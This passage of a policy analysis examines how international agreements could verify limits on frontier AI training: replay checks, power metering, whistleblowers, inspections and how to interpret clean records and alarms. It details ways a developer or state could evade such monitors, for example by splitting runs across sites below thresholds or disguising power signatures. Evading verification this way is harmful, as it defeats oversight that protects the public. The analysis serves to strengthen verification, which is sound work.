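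Training the same model on 1 trillion tokens takes a million times as much text as the request and 3 million times as many operations. A run cut into short steps still looks different from inference, because each step starts from the weights and optimiser records left by the previous one. These take up about 1,200 gigabytes, 600,000 times the size of the request.

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a test based on this difference. It calls a workload compartmentalized if the work splits into such small pieces, and argues that a data center could not pass during a frontier training run, even with algorithms designed to defeat the test. The monitor would not need to see the model or the customers' data.

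The test could also close much of the gap that reinforcement learning leaves in link limits. If the monitored chips may use only a fixed set of approved weights, attempts generated with newer weights will not match when the monitor repeats them. Even Miahi and Belilovsky's compressed updates, at 140 megabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters, are 70 times larger than the input of a million-token request. Because developers release new models, an agreement would have to limit how often an operator could register new weights, or require proof of how it made them.

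A monitor can catch a large lie by repeating very few jobs. Suppose an operator passes off the whole 10^26 FLOP run as inference with the 100-billion-parameter model. It must declare about 500 million false jobs of a million tokens each, and a monitor who repeats one job in 10 million will pick about 50 of them. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, there would be 5 million false jobs, and a monitor who repeats one in a million would have less than a 1% chance of missing them all. So replay, unlike satellites or registers, remains effective at the strictest limit anyone has proposed, provided the chips are declared.

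The operator could instead leave the secret job out of its declarations and say that the chips were idle or slow. To catch this, Baker and colleagues would compare the time the chips were active with the time the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × best achievable utilisation)

Utilisation is the difficult term because it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job and the hardware. If the monitor assumes 40% but the operator can reach 50%, a fifth of the hours the monitor counts as explained are free for other work. On a 1-gigawatt campus with about 700,000 H100s, that would be 140,000 chips, nearly five times what the 10^26 FLOP run needs. If the monitor assumes too high a figure, honest operators will appear to be hiding something.

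Power meters can narrow this margin, particularly if the monitor also reruns declared work on its own hardware to measure how much energy the work uses, as Kimpson and colleagues suggest.

### Exact copies, slower service and secrets

Replay works best if the same job always gives exactly the same result, but on AI chips it often does not. The chips round every number, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In one common 16-bit format, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so adding 1 twice to 2,048 gives 2,048, while adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050. *Sable* (2026) points out that results can also change with the program that does the arithmetic and with the number of requests a chip handles at once. A tiny difference may change one word of an answer and then every word after it.

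A dishonest operator could blame any mismatch on this noise, or use it to smuggle information out. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) argues that the noise is largely avoidable. It found that modern inference software gives bit-for-bit identical results if the monitor knows a short list of technical details about the original job.

Software that guarantees identical results under changing conditions can be slower. *Vosti* (2026), a system built to provide this guarantee, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven Llama and Gemma models. It finished its test workload 1.14 to 2.2 times faster than the equivalent modes of vLLM, a widely used inference program, but was still slower than the ordinary settings. *DiFR* (2025) instead tolerates small differences. If the operator shares the random seed it used to choose words, nearly all of the output becomes predictable,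 and false results stand out from the remaining noise. The method already works for spot checks on companies that serve openly available models.

Most of this progress concerns inference. A monitor would check declared training by repeating the stretch between two saved copies of the model. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might invent a training history that passes such spot checks. One defence is to make the operator process its data in a random order it did not choose. This does not work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own data during training.

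Exact replay is harder in a shared cloud, where customers may not know the details it requires. They would also have to keep their inputs, and some would have to accept slower software. These requirements are tolerable if they apply only to customers with thousands of chips, but a limit of 10^24 FLOP would extend them to customers with a few hundred.

Confidentiality is probably the more serious objection, because the operator will not want its model and its customers' conversations on the monitor's computers. The monitor, however, will not trust the operator's computers to report a mismatch. Baker and colleagues propose a jointly guarded cluster in which the monitor supplies and secures the chips, and the operator controls the room and every connection out of it, so that little more than a yes-or-no result can leave.

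Such a restriction protects large files much better than small ones. At 1 kilobit per second, stealing a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. A valuable idea about how to train models might fit in a few kilobytes, which would take less than a minute to steal.

Cryptographic proofs could remove the need for a guarded room. In a zero-knowledge proof, the operator shows that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the weights or the data. Producing these proofs has been very slow. *Sable* cites earlier systems that needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single inference by a model with at most 13 billion parameters. Most governance researchers have therefore regarded such proofs as impractical for frontier training. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) disputes this, but nobody has yet produced such a proof for a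 frontier training run.

### People, money and inspections

Whistleblower programs, which need no new technology, encourage employees to report violations, usually by promising anonymity and often a share of the fine. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate has passed, would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. Rahman wants a parallel program for unauthorised training runs.

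Rahman expects this to work particularly well against divided runs, because people have to buy, install and repair the hardware at every site, and any of them could reveal the run. This argument is convincing for a run spread over thousands of small sites, but much less so for one that rents space in ten commercial data centers. Staff there maintain the machines without knowing what the customer is doing, and only the developer's own team needs to know.

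That team may still be large. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini. But these were commercial products, and a secret project could manage with fewer people, especially as AI takes over more of the engineering. A state could also choose people it trusts and watch them closely. Baker and colleagues propose a partial solution in which inspectors regularly meet employees in person, so that everyone has a safe chance to speak and a state cannot easily single out those who do. Inspectors could also interview staff about a few agreed subjects and look for contradictions.

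Investigators can also trace spending. Rahman estimates that a run on the scale of Llama 3.1-405B, divided among small sites, would take about $441 million of hardware. Private purchases of that size leave records with banks, suppliers and customs offices. The hardware for a run of 10^24 FLOP costs only $1.6 million and would attract no attention. Renting chips avoids the purchase but leaves a series of large payments that need a plausible explanation. For example, an AI developer would look suspicious if it claimed to have spent $1 billion on weather simulations.

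A *challenge inspection* is a visit at short notice to a place suspected of a violation. As a precedent, Rahman cites the nuclear arms treaty under which the United States and Russia have allowed each other up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Inspectors who find one part of a divided run may learn where the others are. But a run that uses a method like Decoupled DiLoCo can continue after losing a site, so Rahman advises inspecting all the suspected sites at the same time.

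In a shared cloud, inspectors have to arrive while the customer is still renting the chips, so they can preserve the contents of the machines and question the customer. They also need a reason to choose that customer among hundreds, so inspections depend on the other checks for a lead.

### What works against firms and against states

Rahman rated how well six countermeasures would work against private groups and against governments. The ratings are judgements, not measurements, and apply to runs divided among small, unregistered sites.

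| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
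| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

No measure is rated above medium against a state, even though states are the parties an international agreement has to restrain. The chip registry and the memory limit would deserve lower ratings for a run in rented data centers, because the chips would already be in registered buildings.

The memory limit is meant to fix a weakness in rules that count only computing speed. Fifty older A100 chips are about as fast as 16 H100s but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, more than three times as much. A site using A100s can therefore stay below the speed limit and hold a much larger model. Rahman estimates that a limit of 1,280 gigabytes would reduce the largest model an unregistered site could hold from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. A cheat would need about five times as many sites to get an equally good model, and a run of 10^25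 FLOP would cost roughly 50% more.

An extra 50% would not stop a determined government. The additional sites matter more, since each one needs equipment and staff that someone might notice. But the limit would not affect the cheapest simulated run of 10^24 FLOP, which used two sites with 16 H100s each. Each site has exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so it already complies.

### Whether six layers are really independent

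Baker and colleagues organise most of these ideas into six layers of verification. They describe the layers as largely independent and think each could eventually verify an agreement by itself. The last two columns of the table test this claim against two ways of dividing a run.

| Layer | How it works | Run in ten declared data centers | Run at thousands of hidden small sites |
|---|---|---|---|
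| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of what they ran | Works if someone combines the records | Fails on chips without the features |
| Network recorders | Devices check data traffic against declarations | Works, since updates leave each site | No recorders there |
| Power sensors and replay | Monitors repeat jobs and account for chip time | Works, with some error at each site | No sensors there |
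| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Few additional insiders | Many additional insiders |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Few people know anything | Inspectors must first find the staff |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepts and hacking | Few signs beyond contracts and payments | Many purchases, sites and messages |

All three technical layers fail at hidden sites because they depend on the monitor knowing where the chips are. Baker and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They write that training across thousands of consumer devices would undermine the on-chip and off-chip layers, but they expect the personnel-based layers to remain useful because so many people would be involved. For runs on smaller clusters of AI chips, they rely on tracking the chips from the factory onwards.

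A size threshold can make the same three layers ineffective even at declared sites. The framework covers the use of thousands of chips for several months, and one tenth of the 10^26 FLOP run would be close to the lower end of that range. If each part falls below the threshold, nobody has to declare it or check it with the chips' records, the recorders or the replay computers. Baker and colleagues suggest halving the thresholds in case a small violation at a declared site is combined with another at a hidden one, but a ten-way split would require thresholds ten times lower.

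The layers that depend on people also share a weakness, because a small, loyal team reduces the chances of a whistleblower, a revealing interview and a recruited spy all at once. The six layers therefore behave more like two groups of three. The two groups are independent of each other, because a cheat who avoids the technical checks by using many small sites needs more people, and one who keeps the team small will probably have to use large, declared data centers.

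Independent checks also hold up better against technical sabotage than against splitting a training run into parts. Breaking a chip's security does not break a separate recorder, which matters because chip security has a poor record. Baker and colleagues cite 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in the relevant features of Intel and AMD processors, and estimate that replacing 4 million insecure AI chips would cost $120 billion.

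### How soon the checks could be ready

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford's AI governance initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules about computation in data centers today, but could after roughly five years of serious effort. Their plan requires special-purpose monitoring hardware in the data centers and a jointly verified facility that can check the results without exposing secrets.

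The estimate already allows for divided training, because Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to spread large runs over many sites with little loss of efficiency. They conclude that verification must cover small data centers as well as large ones. Their assumption is more pessimistic than the evidence so far suggests, but it makes the plan less likely to fail if methods for splitting runs improve. It also greatly increases the number of buildings that need the hardware.

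Security built into the chips would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop it and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use, or about five and a half to eight years in total. During that time, chip production may spread to more countries, which would make it harder to require the security features everywhere. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least developed.

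Amodo Design, a hardware company, has begun small-scale work on prototypes of network recorders and replay equipment for a proposed agreement between the United States and China. *Fides*, a paper on an open-source test version of such a recorder, relays the company's own progress report on 17 engineering tasks, of which four were active, six had not started and seven were not on track. The company was also uncertain about memory wipes, which would regularly clear the chips' memory so that a hidden training run could not keep its progress.

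Funding for this work has been modest. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on tamper-proof monitoring devices attached to AI chips, and another $2 million to $10 million expected in 2025 for work on hardware mechanisms more generally. At the rental price used earlier, $10 million would pay for about a week of the 29,000-chip run.

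## What a clean record or an alarm would prove

Suppose that an agreement to limit training runs has been in force for a year and monitors have found no violation. A sceptic could argue that this means very little:

1. A developer can divide a large training run among several sites.
2. Each part looks like ordinary commercial work.
3. No monitor can connect the parts.
4. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that nobody is cheating.

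### How well the sceptic's premises hold up

Developers can divide a run, but nobody has shown that they can do it at every size that matters. The largest published run over the internet was about 210 times smaller than 10^26 FLOP, and Rahman's estimates for much larger ones are extrapolations. This gap in the evidence casts more doubt on runs scattered over hundreds of small sites than on a split among ten ordinary data centers, because researchers have already trained smaller models with ten replicas. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that divided training may make it hard to exempt even data centers with a few hundred chips from monitoring. A cautious monitor should probably accept that runs can be divided.

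The claim that each part looks like ordinary work is doubtful if it means that monitors would mistake training for something else. Chip and power measurements have identified most training in tests, and the evidence builds up over time. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, one disguise hid training in 55% of five-minute recordings, but their method still caught 68% of the disguised runs within an hour and all within six hours. Against a more effective disguise, it caught 44% within an hour, and monitoring for longer than a day would have caught almost none of the remaining runs.

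However, training is lawful at most commercial sites. If the sceptic means that one tenth of a prohibited run looks like someone else's permitted run, the claim is largely right, and a better classifier would not change that.

The best reply to the claim about connecting the parts is that monitors need to find only one part that its operator cannot explain. Harack and colleagues suggest testing a random sample of small workloads, which they think would be enough to catch a major violation. If a developer split a run into 1,000 jobs and monitors examined one job in 200, they would have a 99% chance of picking at least one part. With only ten parts, they would have to examine about a quarter of all large jobs, as in the audits described earlier.

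Choosing one part of a job to examine helps only if the examination is thorough enough. In a method like DiLoCo, each site regularly receives updates that other sites helped calculate. An operator who had to reproduce the job from its starting weights would have to explain where those updates came from. The sceptic is right about current monitoring, because no one has the authority to demand this from cloud customers today, but an agreement could create that authority.

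### How far a clean record should lower suspicion

The value of a clean record depends on how often monitors would miss a real violation. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 states, each with a 10% chance of cheating, about 100 cheat and 900 comply. If monitors wrongly raise an alarm over 2% of the compliant states, the other 882 have clean records. If the monitors catch 90% of the cheats, they miss 10, so the chance that a state with a clean record is cheating is 10 in 892, or about 1%. If they catch only 40%, they miss 60, and the chance is 60 in 942, or about 6%.

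The same calculation works for any figures:

odds of cheating after a clean record = odds before × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − f)

Here d is the share of violations that monitors detect and f is the false-alarm rate. A clean record divides the odds of a violation by about ten if monitors detect 90% of violations, but reduces them by less than half if monitors detect 40%. If d and f are equal, the record provides no information.

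| Chance of cheating before monitoring | After a clean record, 90% detection | After a clean record, 40% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 1% | 6% |
| 50% | 9% | 38% |

A state that starts with a 50% suspicion and has the better monitoring is still more worried after a clean record than one that starts at 10% and has the worse monitoring. Rivals can therefore disagree in good faith about the same clean record. *The politics of verification*, a Cold War study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), discusses an extreme case, the American maxim that "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." The maxim is true by definition, and no amount of monitoring could satisfy someone who reasons from it.

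The value of d should be the detection rate for the route a cheat would choose. Baker and colleagues point out that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part, because a rational cheat will look for it. If monitors would catch 90% of violations at declared data centers but only 40% at hidden sites, d should be 40%, unless hidden sites cost so much that the cheat would avoid them.

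Gaps in coverage matter for the same reason. Harack and colleagues ask how worried a state should be if a perfect system covered 80% of another party's hardware. If the uncovered 20% were a share of the world's hardware, it would amount to about 4 million H100-equivalents, enough for nearly 140 runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. Monitors would have to account for about 99.9% of the world total to rule out even one such run by chip accounting alone.

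Further clean records help only if each review has a new chance of finding the violation. Suppose the initial chance of a violation is 10%, and each review detects 40% of violations and gives a false alarm 2% of the time. After six independent reviews without an alarm, the chance of a violation falls to about 0.6%. But if the run is at a site that no review covers, or uses a disguise that always defeats the test, repeating the review adds no evidence. Monitors can reduce this problem by changing their methods and choosing sites at random.

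### Why most alarms could be false

An alarm can also be weak evidence, even from an accurate test. Suppose monitors check 10,000 large jobs, of which 10 are illicit. The test detects 95% of illicit jobs and wrongly flags 2% of lawful ones. It will flag about 200 lawful jobs and fewer than 10 illicit ones, so more than 95% of the alarms will be false.

A second check can change this greatly. If it detects 90% of the remaining illicit jobs and clears 98% of the lawful ones, eight or nine illicit jobs and about four lawful ones will remain under suspicion. But the second check must use different evidence, because a lawful job whose readings resembled prohibited training on one power meter will probably produce similar readings on another.

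Dividing a run also gives investigators more chances to find it. If all ten illicit jobs belong to one run and investigators check the alarms in random order, they will reach the first of those jobs after about 20 cases on average. If the whole run were a single flagged job, they would reach it after about 100.

Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave only about 10 false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues came close to this rate in simulation, with three false alarms in 2,000 day-long recordings of facilities without a large training run. However, their test is designed to detect training in a facility that has declared inference. In a commercial cloud, it would correctly flag many lawful training jobs.

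### Innocent explanations

Ordinary business can produce every sign that monitors might look for. The last column of the table lists evidence that could help distinguish innocent cases from hidden training runs.

| Suspicious sign | Innocent explanation | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Regular exchange of data between sites | A company openly trains a permitted model at several sites, or backs up its work | One declaration for all the sites, with a total that fits their chip-hours |
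| A power rhythm like that of training | Servers that only read users' prompts, large batches of tests, or scientific software | Re-running a sample of the work, or metering the customer's own machines |
| A sudden rental of thousands of chips | A product launch or a deadline | Records of user traffic, and whatever the work produced |
| One customer at several providers | Chip shortages, prices, or protection against outages | The customer's total across all providers |
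| Refusal to hand over records | Privacy law, contracts or trade secrets | An inspection that reveals only whether the job complied |

Some false signals come from the equipment. Kimpson and colleagues found a slow rhythm in the power use of an Nvidia A100. The chip's power management caused the rhythm, which appeared whenever the workload varied. They suggest that monitors keep a list of such signals for each facility, as astronomers do when they search for gravitational waves. Monitors would have to protect the list, because it would also help someone trying to hide a training run.

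Several signs together may still be weak evidence. A large AI company that trains across sites will exchange data between them, rent from more than one provider and draw power in the pattern typical of training, all for the same lawful reason. Treating these signs as independent evidence would greatly overstate the case against the company.

Even a refusal to cooperate is ambiguous. According to Harack and colleagues, Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would expose how his regime protected itself. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat non-cooperation as a violation in itself, as nuclear inspectors in effect do. That would give states a reason to answer questions, but a refusal would still not prove that a state had carried out a secret training run.

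### What each side would have to reveal

The dispute over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows how long an accusation can remain unsettled. The treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The Obama administration raised concerns about Russian compliance from 2013, and Russia repeatedly denied breaking the treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. In October 2016 the United States called a meeting of the treaty's commission for such disputes. The United States released the Russian name of the disputed missile, 9M729, only in late 2017, and left the treaty in 2019.

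The accuser's secrecy added to the difficulty. The Heritage Foundation's *Russian Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* recounts that the United States withheld details to protect its intelligence sources, and that Russian officials replied that they could not answer such a vague charge. A state that learned of a secret training run from a spy or an intercepted message would face the same choice between proving its case and protecting its source. It could much more easily show evidence from meters, invoices or network recorders that both sides had agreed to use.

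A commentary in The Moscow Times (2018) proposed that Russia show the missile to American experts so they could judge how far it could fly. The experts could examine features such as the size of its fuel tank, while Russia concealed anything unrelated to range.

For a suspected training run, the equivalent question is how much computation went into one set of weights. A firm would have to reveal where its starting weights came from, which sites contributed to the run and how many chip-hours each one used. It would also have to let inspectors check saved copies of the model against those claims, perhaps on a guarded cluster. It could usually keep its data, its customers' conversations and the model's design secret. A state would have to let its rivals question a company on its territory and inspect machines it might also use for military work.

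Baker and colleagues propose responding to ambiguous evidence in steps. Monitors would first ask for an explanation, then investigate a particular site and, if necessary, apply more intrusive checks there. After that, they could demand a temporary halt to a cluster or impose partial penalties. For a test with 200 false alarms, this seems much more suitable than treating every alarm as an accusation.

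Investigators would also have to decide whether the customer or the cloud provider was to blame. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring providers to report violations and treating a failure to report as a sign of complicity. That sign would be weak in a divided run, because an honest provider may see only one part of it.

### The standard of effective verification

Arms control negotiators accepted long ago that they could not detect everything. *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* (Ifft, 2014) explains that monitoring generally means gathering information, while verification means making a political judgement about whether a party has complied. Governments therefore needed a standard for deciding when the information was good enough.

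The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* traces how the American standard for verifying treaties changed. In the 1970s, officials called a treaty "adequately" verifiable if they were highly confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the threat. The Reagan administration replaced this with "effective" verification, which also covered smaller violations that might call for a political response. In practice the two standards were similar, and the usual test of effective verification is still whether a state could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond.

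Harold Brown, US defense secretary under President Carter, argued that this standard put the Soviet Union in a "double bind". Small-scale cheating might escape notice but would not be worth the political risk, while cheating on a scale that mattered would be visible in time. The argument works only if a violation becomes detectable before it becomes dangerous.

### How large a secret run would matter

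Governments could argue that some undetected production of nuclear weapons was tolerable because existing arsenals were already large. SIPRI describes a proposal to ban the production of nuclear explosives that would have tolerated undetected production of up to 1% of the American stockpile a year, enough for at least 1,000 weapons. That might not have upset the strategic balance, but it would have been very hard to defend in public. A similar tolerance for computing power would be much riskier. One percent of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could carry out about seven training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, and a state might need only one successful run.

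How much a secret model matters depends on how far it surpasses the models other parties already have. If an agreement began today and let everyone keep their current models, a secret run of 10^26 FLOP with current methods would probably produce a model weaker than the best of them, which may have taken about 10^27 FLOP to train. Surpassing the best current models would require a larger run, which would leave more traces.

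| Size of run | H100s for 100 days | Power | Share of the world's chips, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 40 MW | 1 in 700 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 400 MW | 1 in 70 |
| 10^28 FLOP | 2.9 million | 4 GW | 1 in 7 |

Brown's argument is fairly convincing for the last row and perhaps for the middle one, but it weakens as training methods improve. Rahman cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given pretraining result has been falling threefold a year, and assumes a 1.5-fold annual improvement under a strict agreement. After about two years at the faster rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP could match today's models trained with 10^27 FLOP. At the slower rate, this would take between five and six years. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification cannot hold back a given level of capability for ever, and should be used to give states time to prepare defences.

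The argument is also weaker for further training of an existing model. A developer that already has a leading model's weights might be able to improve the model substantially with far less computation than its original training took. A single FLOP threshold for "militarily significant" training would miss this kind of improvement, so an agreement would need a lower threshold for post-training, like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

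### How much time there would be to respond

How often nuclear inspectors have to inspect depends partly on "break-out time", roughly how long a state would need to make a weapon. If a training run takes 100 days, an inspector who visits twice a year could miss it completely. Continuous meters would be much faster, since the simulated tests usually found training within hours.

Investigating the alarms would be the slower step. If investigators could settle five cases a week, they would take about four weeks on average to reach the first part of the ten-part run in the earlier example. They would need 42 weeks to work through all the alarms, nearly three times as long as the run itself. The INF dispute moved even more slowly. A developer could have completed about ten such runs between the first American complaints and the commission's meeting in 2016.

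Stopping a run halfway also leaves the developer with a partly trained model. The weights can be copied, so closing one site does not guarantee that training has ended. Inspectors would have to secure the saved copies as well as the chips, and they could not be certain they had found every copy.

The other party might respond by starting a run of its own. Suppose it confirms the violation on day 60 and has enough chips and staff ready to begin at once. If nobody stops the first run, the violator finishes on day 100 and the other party on day 160. Whether the response came in time depends on what the violator could do with a 60-day lead. Nobody knows this, and it is the main point of disagreement about how good the monitoring has to be.

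### Whether a fair chance of detection is enough

One view is that monitoring only has to make cheating a bad bet. SIPRI contrasts a monitor who demands a 90% chance of detecting a violation with a potential violator whom a 30% chance might deter. A simple calculation shows what this assumes. If p is the chance of detection, G is the gain from an undetected violation and L is the loss from a detected one, cheating pays on average only if:

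(1 − p) × G > p × L

At a 30% chance of detection, a loss about 2.3 times as large as the gain is enough to deter cheating. The cheater also pays for concealment even if nobody finds the run, and may not know how good the other side's intelligence is. These considerations should matter a lot to a company that could lose its chip supply, its customers and its executives' freedom.

The opposing view is that one undetected run could be decisive. If a secret model gave its owner a lasting military or economic advantage, no later penalty would matter much. In the formula, a gain 100 times as large as the loss requires a detection rate above 99%. SIPRI is sceptical about applying such models to real treaties because they leave out most of the politics. Still, the calculation shows why people who agree about the quality of monitoring can disagree about whether it is good enough.

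Cold War critics also doubted that deterrence had worked. *The Verification Issue*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argued that Soviet violations had continued and were often militarily significant, citing the SS-25 missile. A contributor to The Foreign Service Journal (2009) warned that weak monitoring can itself encourage cheating, and that a government that wrongly believes a threat is gone will neglect other ways of dealing with it. Heritage's *Verification and the New START Treaty* adds that the worst agreement is one that restricts the honest party and leaves it unable to deny a violator the benefits of cheating.

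States have adjusted their demands for verification to the stakes. Harack and colleagues note that states accepted a ban on biological weapons without a verification system, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. They accepted the ban on chemical weapons only after they had worked out how to verify it, which took decades. If governments come to see advanced AI as a decisive technology, they will probably demand much more than a 40% chance of detection.

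An agreement could make an undetected run less dangerous by letting the other parties keep enough chips and staff to catch up quickly. This would help deter cheating, because a cheat could expect only a short lead. But the same reserves would let any party start a prohibited run at short notice, leaving monitors less time to detect it.
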